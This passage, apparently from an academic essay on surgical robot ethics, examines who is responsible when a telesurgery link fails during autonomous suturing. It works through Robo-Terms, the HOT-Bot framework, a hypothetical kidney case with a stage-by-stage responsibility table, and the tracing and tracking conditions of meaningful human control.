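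Robo-Terms are meant to settle who is responsible at each stage of using a robot. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues modelled them on Incoterms, the standard terms that exporters and importers use to fix when costs and risks pass from seller to buyer. With standard terms, two hospitals would not need to write a new agreement for every operation, and a powerful manufacturer would find it harder to slip in unusual conditions.

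Responsibility for a patient doesn't pass entirely from one surgeon to another, since both can be to blame for the same injury. Robo-Terms could specify who must act, who must explain and who pays, but no contract can determine who deserves blame. The researchers who proposed Robo-Terms say the proposal needs more work and depends on the parties accepting it.

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, propose the HOT-Bot framework, in which HOT stands for humane, oversight and transparency. Jones is a paediatric surgeon, and Bramstedt heads bioethics at the drug company Roche. They argue that, for now, a surgeon must stay involved and be able to override the robot at all times. They also argue that the robot should alert the surgeon when it is uncertain, and that labels and consent forms should disclose the use of AI. In one of their fictional cases, a robot misses a cancer while no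 surgeon is watching, and the patient does not know that the robot uses AI.

Jones and Bramstedt describe the framework as an ethical scaffold rather than a set of engineering solutions, and it is most useful as a reminder of what to discuss. Its oversight rule is hard to apply during link loss, when a remote surgeon can't override anything and only someone beside the patient could satisfy it. The framework also leaves ultimate accountability with the surgeon. That is reasonable if she only has to explain what happened, but otherwise it could make her a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over.

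### A kidney operation with a ten-second link loss

The following case is hypothetical, because it combines telesurgery on a patient with autonomous suturing of soft tissue, which is still mostly laboratory work.

A remote surgeon has cut a tumour out of a patient's kidney. The kidney's artery is clamped to limit bleeding, and she has delegated the stitching that will close the gap. When the needle is halfway through the tissue, her commands and video both stop for ten seconds.

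The suturing software runs on a computer beside the patient, so it could continue after the remote surgeon loses her connection. Both surgeons have approved a fallback that lets the robot bring the needle out if that takes less than two seconds and little force. The robot must then hold still without pulling on the thread. An alarm sounds, and the local surgeon reaches the second console after seven seconds and takes operating authority. When the connection returns, the remote surgeon can see the video again, but the local surgeon keeps control.

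| Stage | Who decides | What they must know | What they can stop | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | The developer's head of safety | How often the policy misplaces stitches, and what the robot does if the link fails mid-stitch | Release of the robot or an update | Test results, known limits, software version |
| Hospital approval | The heads of the safety committees at both hospitals | The test results, the quality of the connection, the local surgeon's experience | The programme | Signed approval and its conditions |
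| Surgical plan | Both surgeons, with the patient's consent | The patient's anatomy, each surgeon's role, the fallback for each step | The operation, or the delegation of suturing | Plan and consent in the medical record |
| Delegated step | Remote surgeon | Whether the view is clear and the planned stitches are sound | The suturing, while the link works | Her approvals and commands, and the video she saw |
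| Link loss | Local surgeon, who can interrupt the fallback | That the link has failed, and what the robot will do next | The robot, with a button beside the patient | Network state and every movement of the robot |
| Takeover | Local surgeon | Where the needle is, and how long the artery has been clamped | The remote console's access to the instruments | Who took authority, and when |
| Later review | A named reviewer from neither surgical team | The combined logs and both surgeons' accounts | Further use of delegated suturing | Findings for the patient, both hospitals and the registry |

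In their guidelines for telesurgical support, Mori and colleagues already require parts of this, including approval through each hospital's safety management system, a written plan and reports to a registry. They assume that a surgeon moves the instruments, so a hospital would have to add the checks on the step delegated to the robot.

Ten seconds makes little difference to a kidney whose artery is clamped for many minutes. The danger comes from what the robot does in the first two seconds and from any confusion afterwards. Suppose the needle tears the kidney as it comes out. A reviewer can trace the injury to a person who could have made a different decision. If the log shows that the robot used more force than the fallback allowed, it malfunctioned and the developer has to explain why. If the force stayed within the limit but the kidney was unusually fragile, the reviewer would ask whether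 the developer had tested fragile kidneys and whether the surgeons knew this one was fragile.

The table could also recreate the problem of many hands, even though people have signed it. Each person might have done a small job adequately and assume the tear was somebody else's concern. The hospitals should therefore name one person before the operation, most sensibly the local surgeon, to explain any injury to the patient.

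### Is approval in advance enough?

In a similar debate about autonomous weapons, Roorda claims that a weapon can stay under sufficient control with no operator present at the moment of attack, as long as commanders have followed proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can come from an earlier decision, but object that following a procedure doesn't guarantee that commanders understand the weapon. Similarly, a surgeon who signed the fallback plan without seeing the robot carry it out might not understand the robot.

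Suppose both surgeons did understand the plan, but the clamp slipped during the link loss and blood filled the view while the robot finished its stitch. Nobody could have predicted that the clamp would slip at that moment, but any surgeon knows that a kidney can bleed, so a plan for link loss should cover bleeding. If the fallback had no rule for sudden bleeding, the people who wrote and approved it are responsible for the omission.

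In another version, the patient has a small extra artery that didn't show on the scan, and the needle goes through it on the way out. A surgeon watching live might have noticed the artery pulsing and stopped. The tracing condition is met because the surgeons and the developer understood the fallback and accepted its risks. But the robot didn't respond to a good reason to stop, so it fails the tracking condition. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, the robot was outside meaningful human control for those two seconds.

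The people who approved the fallback are still responsible for adopting a rule they knew would sometimes be wrong. But it would be unfair to blame them as though they had chosen to pierce the artery, so a narrow responsibility gap remains.

Stopping the robot at once wouldn't always be better. Ficuciello and colleagues argue that surgeons may have to give up meaningful control in some emergencies because the patient would do better if the robot acted freely. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) see the same possible conflict in microsurgery. If a robot is joining vessels too small for the local surgeon to sew, taking over might do more harm than letting it finish. Someone would still have to decide before the operation to let the robot continue, with evidence that it does better alone and with the patient's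 agreement.

Advance approval becomes weaker the longer the robot acts on it and the harder it is to interrupt. A team can reasonably accept the risk of two seconds of unsupervised sewing with a surgeon a few steps away. If the robot worked for twenty minutes with nobody able to intervene, its actions would depend on a decision by people who couldn't see what was happening to the patient.
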